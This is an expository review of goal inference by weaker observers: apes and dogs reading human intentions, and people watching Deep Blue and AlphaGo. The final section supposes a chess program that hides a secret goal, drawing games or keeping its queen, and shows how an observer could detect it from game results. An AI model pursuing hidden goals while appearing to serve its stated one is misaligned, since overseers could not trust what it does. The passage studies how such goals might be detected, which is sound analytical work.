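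Tomasello, Call and Hare proposed in 2003 that apes don't understand cooperative pointing by people because they don't point cooperatively among themselves. When a rival strains to reach a container, the ape needs to infer only that the rival wants what is inside. When a person points, the ape has to infer that the person wants it to learn something, which is a goal about the ape's own mind. An ape that has never known anyone to volunteer the location of food has little reason to consider such a goal.

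Hare suggested an explanation based on motivation. Apes compete for food all the time, so a competitive test may engage abilities that an artificial cooperative one does not. Some researchers' stronger claim, that primates read others only when competing with them, is unlikely given later evidence. Chimpanzees hand people objects that are out of reach, and wild chimpanzees appear to alert groupmates who don't know about a nearby snake more than groupmates who do. But a chimpanzee that understands what someone else needs may still not expect others to inform it, so these cases are also compatible with the first explanation.

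### When the actor knows more than the ape

Most research on what apes understand about knowledge puts the ape in the better-informed position. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, had a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food placed behind one of two barriers. The subordinate always saw where the food went, but the dominant only sometimes did. According to Tomasello, subordinates were more willing to go for the food when the dominant had not seen it. They also went for it when a dominant who had seen nothing replaced the one who had watched.

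A subordinate in this position can work from its own picture of the world and keep track of what the rival has missed, but a weaker observer has to recognise that the actor knows something it doesn't, without knowing what that is. Apes seem to notice when they lack a fact. In one experiment, chimpanzees and orangutans chose between two tubes almost at once when they had seen which one held food. When they hadn't, they bent down to look inside first. Using another individual's knowledge to fill the gap is a further ability.

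Povinelli and colleagues tested that step in 1990. A chimpanzee could see that someone was putting food under one of four cups, but not which one. One trainer was present at the time and another came in afterwards. Both then pointed to a cup, but only the first pointed to the right one. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the first trainer. In a new version, both trainers stayed in the room but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees favoured the trainer who could see, but Heyes (2014) notes in *Animal mindreading* that they chose at chance in the first five. They had probably learned to follow whoever had been in the room when the food was hidden in the first version, and whoever had no bag in the second.

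Apes do better when the informed person is pursuing a goal of their own. Buttelmann and colleagues had a person bang or bite one of two plastic eggs, as if trying to open it, and handle the other without interest. Apes of all four species could tell from this which egg contained food. They showed no preference for the banged or bitten egg when they already knew that both were empty, so the livelier action alone did not attract them. Like the players who watched someone else find the amulet, these apes learned a fact they were missing by watching someone who knew more.

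Chimpanzees can also take account of whether a person can act on a preference. Eckert and colleagues let chimpanzees choose which of two people would draw food for them, each from a different mixture of food the chimpanzees liked and food they didn't. Some of the people were known to favour one kind of food. The chimpanzees based their choice on this preference when the person could see the food while drawing, and on the proportions in the mixture when the person could not.

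It is less clear how apes and monkeys understand ignorance. In one looking-time study, rhesus macaques looked longer when an actor who knew where an object was searched in the wrong place. When the actor had a false belief, the monkeys looked equally long wherever he searched. They seem to have expected a knowledgeable actor to search in the right place, and to have had no expectation about where a mistaken one would search. Krupenye and Call note that an animal that treats informed and uninformed actors differently may be attributing ignorance to the uninformed actor, or may only be attributing knowledge to the informed one.

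In all these experiments, the actor knows where something is or can see it. Premack and Woodruff tested whether Sarah also expected people to differ in ability. They showed her an adult and a four-year-old girl facing the same six tasks, with photographs of each giving right and wrong answers. She chose the right answer five times out of six for each. She may not have distinguished between them, but the researchers then remembered that children of four and a half can do all six tasks, so she may equally have been right about both. They offered this second reading only as a joke and planned a better-graded test.

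### Mindreading or behaviour-reading

The main objection to this research, which Povinelli and his colleagues have pressed hardest, is that apes might get every answer right by behaviour-reading. Heyes points out that in the competition with the dominant chimpanzee, a subordinate needs to know only that a rival who is visible while food is being hidden tends to end up with it. The subordinate could also be reacting to the rival's speed, since a dominant who knows where the food is may get there faster. Povinelli's group also had trouble replicating the competition results.

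Later experiments addressed that last possibility by hiding the competitor. Schmelz, Call and Tomasello had two chimpanzees take turns to search for food. The subject saw one piece go under a board, which left the board slanting, and another go into a hidden hole in the table. The competitor saw neither piece being hidden. When the subject chose first, it preferred the slanted board. When it chose second, without having seen what the competitor took, it was more likely to choose the hidden hole, as if it expected the competitor to have noticed the slant and taken the food beneath. Heyes replies that subjects who choose second may only have learned that they are more likely to get food if they avoid the obvious choice after a delay.

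Call and Tomasello accept that someone could invent a behavioural rule to explain almost any single experiment. But they argue that explaining all the experiments this way would take a different rule for nearly every one, and they see no evidence that apes have learned these rules. Where the person behaves identically in both conditions, as with the twirled metal, the rule would also have to cover what happened beforehand. They add that many of the experiments are modelled on tests of infants, so a consistent critic would also have to deny that infants understand goals.

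Heyes agrees that critics have relied too much on rules they made up from common sense, but she thinks defenders have underestimated what ordinary learning can do. Suppose a chimpanzee has learned to keep away from food that a dominant watched someone hide. It then sees the dominant watch another animal glance repeatedly at a hiding place, and keeps away from that place too. The chimpanzee may have inferred what the dominant knows, or it may have come to associate glancing with hiding, because animals that hide food also tend to glance at the spot, and responded to one as it would to the other.

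In 1998 Heyes had proposed a test that would be harder to explain in this way. An animal would wear two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside, one transparent and one opaque, and then see a person wearing one of the pairs. To know whether the person could see, the animal would have to draw on its own experience with the goggles. Karg and colleagues ran a version with boxes instead of goggles. Chimpanzees learned that they could see through one box's lid but not the other's. Later they competed with a human who faced the lids directly, while they viewed the lids from an angle at which both looked opaque. The chimpanzees preferred to steal from the box whose lid really was opaque. They took into account that the human could see through a lid that looked opaque to them, though only because they had seen through it themselves before.

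Butterfill and Apperly offer a middle position, which they call minimal theory of mind. On this account, an animal can keep track of mental states without representing them as such, much as it can avoid poisonous food by smell while knowing nothing of toxicology. Heyes, who finds the account exceptionally promising, summarises it in four principles:

- Some movements are directed at goals.
- An agent can act on an object only if it has encountered it, which depends on such things as distance, lighting and which way the agent is facing.
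- To act successfully, the agent must have "registered" the object in its place, meaning that this is where it last encountered the object.
- The agent will act as if the object is still where it registered it, even if the object has since moved.

The last principle is enough to pass the test with the gorilla costume, because a registration can be out of date just as a belief can be false. Registration connects an agent with an object and a place but leaves out how the agent thinks of the object. A woman looking for a colleague might see the gorilla hide on the left without realising that he is the one in the costume. An ape that tracks registrations should expect her to look for him there, since she encountered him going in, but an ape that understands beliefs should not. Krupenye and Call therefore recommend tests involving mistaken identity, because all three accounts predict that apes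 will succeed when an object merely changes place.

The accounts differ most in how far an ape's success should carry over to new situations. A learned rule works in situations like those where the ape learned it. An observer that represents goals can predict an actor who uses unfamiliar means, which Call and Tomasello regard as the main advantage of reading goals. An observer with only a minimal theory of mind could handle new movements and new places, but would mispredict the actor when the actor's behaviour depends on how it thinks about things. A more capable actor is likely both to use unfamiliar means and to think in unfamiliar ways.

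Some of the best evidence that apes can extend what they know to new situations comes from a competition that Melis and colleagues devised. A human sat in a booth with her head lowered, unable to see the chimpanzee, and would grab the food if she heard anything. The chimpanzee could reach for the food through a tunnel with a noisy door or one with a silent door, having learned about the doors earlier in a different setting. Chimpanzees preferred the silent door from the first trials, whereas Povinelli's chimpanzees had needed practice before they stopped following a man with a bag over his head. Even so, a chimpanzee might have learned long before the experiment that noise near food attracts rivals, and researchers would need to know a great deal about its past to rule that out.

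## Dogs watching people

If breeding and practice can make a weaker mind good at inferring a stronger mind's goals, dogs should be good at inferring people's goals. Pet dogs spend their lives among people, and *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* (Benz-Schwarzburg, Monsó and Huber, 2020) dates the start of domestication to between 15,000 and 30,000 years ago. People have since bred dogs to hunt, herd and guard, and a dog does these jobs better if it responds to what people are doing.

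### Fetching what a person points at

Chimpanzees may do worse than dogs at following a helpful point because they don't expect help. Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, therefore tested both species with an experimenter who pointed at an object she wanted for herself. Two everyday objects, such as a sponge and a leather case, lay where the animal could get them but the experimenter could not. She pointed at one, looked back and forth between it and the animal, and said "Give it to me!" in a stern voice. The animal earned food by bringing her that object. The 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees had 16 trials each, so guessing would get about eight right.

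The dogs averaged 11.16 correct choices and the chimpanzees 8.15. The chimpanzees understood the exchange, since they handed over the object they had picked in about 96 per cent of trials, but the experimenter's pointing did not affect which object they picked. The dogs did not learn the task during the test, since 24 of the 32 chose correctly on the first trial, compared with 9 of the 20 chimpanzees. Part of the gap came from the set-up, because half of the dogs had no barrier between them and the experimenter, and they did better than the other half. The dogs that had a barrier, as the chimpanzees did, still averaged 10.13.

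These averages overstate how well the typical dog did. Only nine dogs individually scored reliably above chance, and another 34 never reached the test because they would not fetch a motionless object in the warm-up. The chimpanzees had also been selected for willingness to fetch, so the comparison covers only willing fetchers of both species.

The chimpanzees failed even though they readily follow a person's gaze to a distant object. Kirchhofer and colleagues suggest that pointing is harder to understand because the animal also has to work out why the person wants its attention.

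### Command or information

A dog might fetch the right object without working out why the person pointed. Kirchhofer and colleagues mention the hypothesis that dogs take human gestures as orders about where to go and what to do. A dog that treated every point as an order would also find hidden food, because it would go where the person sent it. The fetching test cannot show whether dogs treat every point this way, because the person in that test really was ordering the dog to fetch.

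Some evidence fits the command hypothesis. *Is dogs’ tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues influenced by humans’ auditory perspective?* cites an experiment by Chijiiwa and colleagues in which dogs saw a person take food out of one container while another still held food. The dogs more often chose the container the person had just emptied.

Other evidence counts against the idea that dogs take points as orders. Benz-Schwarzburg and colleagues discuss experiments in which dogs ignored points that they knew to be wrong, and followed children's points as often as adults'. If dogs took points as orders, we would expect them to obey adults more than children, and to go where they were sent whether or not they expected food. Scheider, Grassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice*, also found that dogs searched more persistently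 in a place where they had found food before, and more after a high, informative tone of voice than after a low, commanding one. The high voice may have excited them, but if they took points as orders, the commanding voice should have worked at least as well.

Dogs therefore seem to treat pointing as a strong suggestion. They can override it when they know better, but they don't always.

### Informants who are wrong

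In 2021, Lonardo, Huber and others tested how 260 dogs respond when a person's suggestion conflicts with what the dogs have seen. *Popperian Dogs*, a review, describes the design. Each dog saw food being moved from one bucket to another, and then an informant suggested the bucket that was now empty. The informant had either watched the move and knew the suggestion was wrong, or had been out of the room and was mistaken.

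Overall, 38.5 per cent of the dogs chose the empty bucket, and more did so when the informant was mistaken than when the informant knew better. *Investigating belief understanding in children* notes that this reverses the usual prediction that an observer who understands false beliefs will disregard someone who missed the move. Terriers were the exception among the breeds.

The result is hard to interpret. The dogs may have distinguished an honest mistake from a deliberately bad suggestion, and trusted the person who made the mistake. But trust doesn't explain well why a dog would choose an empty bucket just after watching the food go into the other one. The informant's outdated view may instead have interfered with the dog's own memory. *Is dogs’ tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues* compares the result with experiments in which another person's perspective biases infants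 or chimpanzees even though it is irrelevant to their task.

In *Canine perspective taking* (2025), Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues call the 2021 study the strongest evidence so far that dogs take another's perspective. They also point out that a dog could tell the two informants apart by the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, and that the same rule could explain some of the infants' and apes' results.

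Dogs do better at choosing an informant when they don't know where the food is. In *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following*, Catala, Mang and colleagues (2017) found that 16 dogs preferred to follow the pointing of someone who had seen the food being hidden over that of someone who had not. According to Huber and colleagues, the two informants looked in the same direction and differed only in their position relative to the person hiding the food.

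Huber and colleagues then tested whether dogs take account of a person they can't see. Each dog explored a room with two feeding places. From one, but not the other, it could look through a gap in the curtains and see a woman chopping carrots. She later forbade the dog to take sausage from two plates, one in each place, and left. When a loudspeaker played the sound of chopping, 28 of 36 dogs went first to the plate that had been out of her sight. When it played street noise, 20 of 37 did, which is close to chance.

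The dogs had only one earlier visit to learn where she was visible, and they couldn't observe her behaviour when they chose. They may have inferred that she could see one plate and not the other. Or they may have remembered where they had seen her and avoided that spot, without thinking about what she could see. Huber and colleagues accept that their data fit both explanations. They also cite an experiment in which dogs failed when they could work out what a person saw only from their own experience with a new kind of barrier. Chimpanzees passed a comparable test with box lids.

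### What breeding contributed

According to the domestication hypothesis, dogs are good at following human signals because people selected them for cooperation and communication. Much of the support comes from comparisons with wolves. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* notes that at three months old, dogs already follow a brief pointing gesture from a distance better than wolves do, which leaves little time for them to have learned it.

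Benz-Schwarzburg and colleagues describe research at the Wolf Science Center in Austria in which hand-raised wolves paid as much attention to people as dogs did. The wolves could also do better than dogs at learning by watching one of their own kind. This work led to a rival proposal, the canine cooperation hypothesis, which holds that wolves were already attentive and cooperative with one another, and that domestication mainly made dogs less afraid of people. A less fearful animal stays closer to people and sees more of what they do.

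Experience also affects how well dogs follow human signals. *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication* cites several studies in which dogs with less exposure to people, such as shelter dogs, did relatively poorly. Animals can follow pointing gestures without a history of domestication. *In what sense are dogs special?* reports that bottlenose dolphins and a grey seal had the highest success rates in a review of many species.

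The psychologist Clive Wynne, among the main critics of the domestication hypothesis, reported with Monique Udell and Nicole Dorey in 2008 that wolves outperformed dogs in following human social cues. Kirchhofer and colleagues accept that wolves can learn to use human pointing, but say that they need special training and that dogs acquire the skill earlier. Both sides could be right if breeding gave dogs a readiness to stay near people and watch them, and daily life taught them what to watch for. Neither that readiness nor that learning would amount to an ability to infer goals.

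### Refusals and fumbles

The first unwilling–unable test on dogs came from Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*. They tested 51 pet dogs, each of which took pieces of food from an experimenter through a gap in a transparent partition. The experimenter then withheld food in three ways:

- In the unwilling condition, she held out a piece, snatched it back with a "ha-ha!" and put it on the floor in front of her.
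- In the clumsy condition, she dropped it with an "oops!" and it rolled down a ramp to the same spot.
- In the blocked condition, an assistant had closed the gap. The experimenter tried to pass the food through, said "oh!" and put it down.

The dogs could walk round the partition to get the food. Schünemann and colleagues expected them to hesitate if the experimenter meant to keep it, and to go sooner if she had meant them to have it. On average, 43 per cent of each dog's total waiting time fell in the unwilling condition, 32 per cent in the clumsy one and 25 per cent in the blocked one. Some dogs also sat or lay down, which happened 17 times, 11 of them in the unwilling condition.

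Schünemann and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The exclamation in the unwilling condition had a slightly more negative tone, which the dogs may have heard as a command to wait. The experimenter knew which condition she was acting out and could have given other cues without meaning to. Dogs are good at picking up human emotion. Benz-Schwarzburg and colleagues describe dogs that learned to tell happy women's faces from angry ones by seeing only half of each face, and could then do so from the other half. People also train dogs around food, so a dog may have learned that it won't get food someone has just pulled away.

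*Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments, with 48 dogs each, that removed some of these problems. A fence kept the dogs away from both the experimenter and the dropped food. She wore a face mask, kept a neutral expression and said nothing during the test. In the first experiment, eight cameras filmed each dog and a machine-learning system tracked its position in three dimensions, so the results did not depend only on people scoring the videos.

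Since the dogs could no longer fetch the food themselves, the researchers expected them to give up sooner on an unwilling person, as the chimpanzees had in 2004. The dogs did spend more time away from the experimenter when she teased them than when she fumbled, and they looked away from her more often and visited their owners more. Tracking showed that they also explored more of the room when teased.

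But the dogs spent even more time away when a panel blocked the feeding holes, although the experimenter was trying to feed them. They often went to the side of her enclosure, where food could have passed through the wire mesh. They may have been looking for another way to get it, and so responding to the obstacle rather than to what she wanted. Only sitting and lying down distinguished teasing from both kinds of inability. Völter and colleagues point out that chimpanzees in the 2004 study also did not leave significantly sooner when the experimenter teased them than when an obstacle blocked her.

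In the second experiment, one person teased the dogs and another fumbled. The dogs again spent more time away from the teaser. Afterwards both people stood still and the dog could approach either. Of the 47 dogs that approached someone, 47 per cent went first to the clumsy person. When the two then pointed at different bowls, dogs chose the clumsy person's bowl 46 per cent of the time. Neither result differed reliably from chance, so the dogs showed no measurable preference in either test.

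A dog that understood that only one of the two people wanted to feed it might be expected to use this when choosing between them later. However, both people had successfully fed the dog equally often between test trials, which Völter and colleagues suggest could have cancelled out any preference. Some dogs may also have gone to the teaser to appease her while others went to the clumsy person in the hope of food. The lack of an overall preference doesn't show that the dogs missed the difference in intention, though a preference would have been good evidence that they had noticed it.

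Wynne's doubts apply here too. Völter and colleagues cite Udell and Wynne for the view that dogs have learned rules linking what people do with what happens next, and accept that such rules could explain part of their results. At home, dogs often get to eat food that someone drops, while people tend to pull food away when the dog isn't allowed it. Schünemann and colleagues reply that dogs differ in their experience of people, so learned associations should have produced more variation between dogs than they found. This is not a strong reply, because nearly every pet dog has seen someone drop food. Schünemann and colleagues also recommend testing dogs that have had little contact with people, and wolves.

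### The same object or the same place

Two studies of dogs have used versions of Woodward's goal-switch test, and their results conflict. Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde (2014), in *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?*, staged the test live. The room held two objects, a globe and a watering can. A woman repeatedly entered and handled the same object until the dog's looking time had fallen by half. The objects then changed places. The 19 dogs that watched her looked for an average of 6.5 seconds when she went to the new object, and 3.9 seconds when she went to the old object in its new place.

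Another 21 dogs watched a black box bump into the objects. An experimenter behind a curtain pushed the box with a stick. The dogs looked for 4.1 seconds when the box went to the new object and 5.6 seconds when it went to the new place, but the difference was not reliable. Like Woodward's infants, the dogs seemed to connect a person, but not a box, with a particular object.

These figures are averages over three trials of each kind. On the first trial alone, dogs watching the woman looked for 6.9 seconds at the new object and 5.9 at the new place, but the difference was again not reliable. The dogs may also have hoped that a person with a new object would do something interesting for them, such as play or produce food. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues can't exclude this, but note that few dogs investigated the objects when given the chance.

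Lonardo and colleagues tested whether dogs look at an actor's goal before the actor reaches it. In their first experiment, 13 dogs rested their heads on a chinrest and watched the videos that Kano and Call had made for apes, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. After a hand had grasped one of two toys, the toys changed places and the hand stopped before reaching either, as in Cannon and Woodward's test of infants. On average, 27 per cent of dogs looked first at the toy the hand had grasped before, 29 per cent looked first at the other toy, now in its place, and the rest looked at neither. The dogs mainly preferred whichever toy was higher on the screen.

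The hand moved quickly, and dogs rarely see hands from above, so Lonardo and colleagues ran a second experiment with slower videos and the toys side by side. Nineteen dogs took part, including 11 from the first experiment. They saw either a whole person walk up to a toy and kick it, or a box that seemed to move by itself bump into one. In the test, only 11 dogs looked at either toy before the person moved. Three looked first at the old toy and eight at the one in the old place, too few dogs to show a preference.

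This time the video showed the completed action. The dogs looked equally long at both outcomes, but their pupils were larger when the actor took a new path to the old toy than when it took the old path to a new toy. This was true of both the person and the box. Pupils can widen when something violates an expectation, so the dogs seem to have expected the actor to go to the same place again. The infants in Ganglmayer and colleagues' study made the same prediction, as shown by where they looked.

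The methods differed enough that both results could be right. The dogs in the 2014 study watched a live person touch an object with her hands, and they typically needed nine repetitions before they lost interest. Lonardo and colleagues showed the action on video, and only three times. Anticipatory looking may also be a poor measure for dogs, because their eyes move more slowly than people's and the dogs seldom looked ahead even in the familiarisation videos. Lonardo and colleagues also calculate that their sample was probably too small to detect even a large effect on anticipatory looks.

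The pupil result, which favours places, conflicts with the 2014 looking times, which favour objects. As further evidence for places, Lonardo and colleagues cite the finding that dogs tended to copy where a person had acted when they could instead have copied which object the person had handled. Dogs can probably learn that a person is interested in a particular object, but it does not seem to be what they notice first.

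### The person or the gate

A dog can tell a refusal from a fumble without understanding why the fumble happened. Researchers have also tested whether dogs consider the reasons for an action, and found little good evidence that they do. Schünemann and colleagues describe an experiment in which dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw. The watching dogs used their paws if the demonstrator's mouth had been free, but used their mouths if the demonstrator had been holding a ball in its mouth. This resembles the behaviour of the infants who worked out why a woman had switched on a light with her head, but a later study suggested that the ball had distracted the dogs, so that they missed the paw action.

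Bastos and colleagues adapted Gweon and Schulz's toy experiment to use people opening gates, a sight most pet dogs know well. The dog's owner sat behind a fence with two gates, and two experimenters took turns trying both. In the first experiment, one person opened both gates and the other opened neither, so the failures were due to the person. In the second, both people opened the same gate but not the other, so the failures were due to the gate.

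Each experimenter then stood with a hand on one of the gates, and the owner called the dog. A dog that had worked out the cause should have gone to the competent person in the first experiment and to the working gate in the second. In each experiment, twenty dogs did two trials each and showed no reliable preference.

Bastos and colleagues report their main results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, values above 1 favour the hypothesis that the dogs' choices differed from chance, and values below 1 favour chance. The Bayes factor for choosing the competent person, in the first experiment, was 0.289, which means the data were about three and a half times more probable if the dogs chose at random. For choosing the working gate, in the second experiment, it was 0.196, or about five times more probable. The time dogs spent near each person favoured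 chance more strongly, with a Bayes factor of 0.082. But a second analysis of the gate choices that treated each trial separately gave 0.955, which is almost no evidence either way.

The dogs watched every attempt, since each dog's name was called first and nobody began until it looked. The experimenters also marked the outcome with a cheerful "Yay!" or a disappointed "Aww". However, the dogs had to remember what two people had done at two gates while those people moved around the room, and the owner's call may have made them forget. Dogs don't usually open gates themselves, so they may not notice which ones work.

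Chijiiwa and colleagues had earlier found that female dogs preferred a person who had opened a jar to one who had failed. Bastos and colleagues suggest that those dogs may have found the task easier because the people stayed still, or may simply have been drawn to where something had happened. They argue that if dogs keep failing simpler versions of the gate test, their success in other social tasks may reflect evolved or learned responses to cues, without a causal understanding of other minds. That would also weaken the case that dogs understand inability in the unwilling–unable test.

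### Goals that nobody signals to the dog

People also have goals that don't interest their dogs. According to Schünemann and colleagues, dogs help someone reach a goal only if the person explicitly communicates it or if the goal appeals to the dog. Piotti and Kaminski (2016), in *Do Dogs Provide Information Helpfully?*, tested this with 24 dogs that had watched a woman write on a notepad. While she was out, a helper hid a dog toy in one box and put the notepad, a stapler or nothing in another. The woman came back holding her pen and asked where "it" had gone.

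The dogs looked back and forth between the woman and the toy more often than between her and the other box, whatever that box held. There was some sign that they had noticed what she needed, because the dogs that had watched most attentively as she wrote looked at the other box for longer when it held the notepad, and for less time when it held the stapler. In a second study, 48 dogs saw either the notepad or the stapler hidden, with no toy. They looked back and forth between the woman and the box equally often in both cases, but they gazed for longer at the notepad's box when she spoke to them in a high voice. Piotti and Kaminski suggest that the dogs may have recognised the notepad as what she was searching for, without understanding that she didn't know where it was.

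Ostensive cues, such as eye contact or calling a name, show a dog that a message is meant for it. These cues make a difference, but they don't fully explain which goals dogs read and which they miss. Völter and colleagues cite a study in which dogs followed a point more often when the person made eye contact than when she stretched out her arm to check her watch. But the carrot-chopper was out of the room when dogs avoided the plate she could have seen, and the woman with the watering can gave the dogs no signals. In the gate experiments, people called the dogs by name, and the dogs still did not work out what had gone wrong.

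A dog responds best to a person's behaviour when it affects what will happen to the dog. It responds well to signs that someone wants it to fetch something, will hand over food, or might stop it from stealing the food. It does much worse at working out what a person wants for her own purposes, or why her attempt failed. The main exception is the 2014 goal-switch study, whose result Lonardo and colleagues could not support. Dogs have also had the most opportunity to learn in situations that affect them, so we cannot tell from this pattern whether they infer goals or have learned what usually follows.

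All these goals are immediate. Schünemann and colleagues distinguish an intention in action, such as walking the dog now, from a prior intention, such as planning to walk it tomorrow. They tested only the first kind, and they note that some researchers doubt whether animals can have prior intentions, let alone attribute them to people.

Signals that call a dog's attention can also cause it to make less efficient or mistaken choices, according to *Using mobile eye tracking*. *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?* describes two ways such signals might work and a hiding game that could distinguish them. A person hides a reward several times in one place and then in another. If the signals only hold the dog's attention, it should find the reward in both places. If the dog takes them as a lesson about where to search, it should go back to the first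 place even after watching the reward go into the second.

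## People watching stronger chess and Go players

In chess and Go, people are the weaker observers. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players ever, in 2016. Spectators can see the whole board in both games, so they have the same facts about the position as the program, but they lack its planning ability and perhaps some of its concepts.

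### Sure of the winner, unsure of the move

Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A person who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict all its moves. The article *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, sets out this argument. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who noticed that authors have a similar problem when they write about minds greater than their own.

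The same person can still be almost certain that Deep Blue will win. Vingean uncertainty is the term for being unsure of a smarter agent's next action while fairly sure of the outcome it will bring about. In Go, the outcome is even easier to predict. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, a player that far behind should expect to win about one game in 1,600.

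Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a brilliant player if one can't predict his moves. A weak player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move will choose the move that looks best to them, and would guess the same for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is better does, however, affect who the weak player expects to win.

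Deep Blue's goal also affects how a spectator should interpret its surprising moves. Imagine a machine that picks its moves at random, using the spectator's own estimate of how likely Deep Blue is to play each one. The spectator's forecast is the same for both machines in any position. But an unexpected move from Deep Blue probably has a strength the spectator missed, whereas an unexpected move from the random machine is probably a mistake. The spectator is justified in trusting Deep Blue's surprising moves only if Deep Blue is trying to win.

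### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

This works for an unaided person trying to predict every move of a better chess player, but it doesn't rule out predicting most of them. Someone who foresaw nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves could still lose because of the moves they missed. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict such systems better than chance. People can also improve with study. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing its most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee, at 1 in 10,000. Yet *Hybrid social learning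 in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human players' moves have matched those of a similar program much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available.

The proof also assumes that the person has no help. Someone with a second copy of a chess program could run it to find out what the first will play, without getting any better at chess, at least if the program always makes the same choice in the same position. Arbital's version of the principle excludes this case by specifying prediction "without machine aid". One reader commented on that article that even without a machine, a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though it would take impossibly long.

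An actor can be smarter than people without being unpredictable to them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. A program that is worse than people overall can also surprise them if it searches among options that people handle badly, so a surprising move is weak evidence of a capability gap.

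None of this settles whether an observer can infer goals. Yampolskiy claims that people can't predict all of a superintelligence's actions even if they know its ultimate goals, but he allows that they might learn those goals in some cases. Inferring a goal doesn't require predicting the action, because inverse planning starts from an action the observer has already seen. A spectator who would never have found a checkmating move can still see that it is checkmate. However, the capability gap can mislead the observer about which goal the move fits, as it did in the corridor.

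### Goals that the rules give away

Deep Blue is a poor example of inferring a stronger mind's goal, because its spectators already knew the goal. The rules of chess define winning, and IBM built the machine to win. Spectators could therefore be confident of the outcome without learning anything about its goal from its moves.

The AlphaGo match shows how even a small error about the goal can mislead spectators. A Go player wins by finishing with more points than the opponent, and the margin doesn't matter. Irpan (2016), who blogged about the match as it took place, notes that commentators were puzzled when AlphaGo made moves that seemed to give up points for nothing. AlphaGo was choosing moves to maximise its chance of winning, not its score. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. A commentator who assumed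 that it was maximising points would see these moves as errors, even though they were good moves for maximising its chance of winning.

The two goals lead to different moves mainly when AlphaGo is already ahead and can give up points to make its win safer. For much of a close game, a spectator could be wrong about AlphaGo's goal and see no evidence against their view.

Kasparov knew what Deep Blue was trying to do, but doubted that the machine was choosing its own moves. Although he was the best human player of the time, he could not tell from the moves alone what kind of mind had produced them. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue patiently built a better position and then denied him any counterplay. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Kasparov was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20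 years.

### A program with a secret goal

Suppose instead that a very strong chess program secretly aims for a draw. A novice watches it play much weaker opponents. The novice knows the rules and can see the result, but can't tell a good move from a bad one. Assume that a program trying to win would draw 5 per cent of these games and win the rest, while one aiming for a draw would draw 95 per cent. The novice initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the program is aiming for a draw.

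The first game is a draw. A draw is 19 times as likely if the program is trying to draw as if it is trying to win, but the novice initially thought the goal of drawing so unlikely that its probability rises only to about 2 per cent. A grandmaster might learn much more from the same game, because they would notice if the program had passed up an easy checkmate.

If the next four games are also draws, the odds reach about 2,500 to 1 in favour of the secret goal. After a hundred games with 95 draws, the novice can be practically certain of it without having understood any of the moves. The program could use its skill to make each draw look hard-fought, but it can't hide the results without giving up its goal.

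The novice needs to know how strong the opponents are. A hundred draws against one unfamiliar opponent might just mean that the two were evenly matched, since a program trying to win would also draw often against an equal. Draws against beginners, club players and world champions alike would be much harder to explain this way, because the program can't be evenly matched with all of them. Infants seem to use a similar cue when they attribute a goal to something that reaches the same target by different routes.

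Suppose the program has a secret goal of keeping its queen, and plays to win only as long as it can do so without losing her. Against weak opponents it wins nearly every game, so a novice who looks only at results will conclude that its only goal is to win. A novice who also checks whether the queen survives can do better. If a program that aims only to win still has its queen at the end of 40 per cent of its games, then one game in which the queen survives raises the probability of the secret goal from, say, 1 in 1,000 to only 1 in 400. Eight such games in a row make the secret goal more likely than not, and a hundred seem to put it beyond doubt.

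But a hundred games may not be enough to distinguish a program whose goal is to keep its queen from one whose only goal is to win but which overrates the queen's usefulness for winning. Only some positions can help tell them apart, such as those where giving up the queen clearly wins and keeping it does not. A novice won't recognise these positions, and even a grandmaster may miss them.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a queen sacrifice found by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king. This let it later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players usually count as a bad trade, and still come out ahead. A grandmaster given the position chose a more natural bishop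 move and missed the idea. An observer who doesn't see such a sacrifice can't learn anything when a program doesn't play it.

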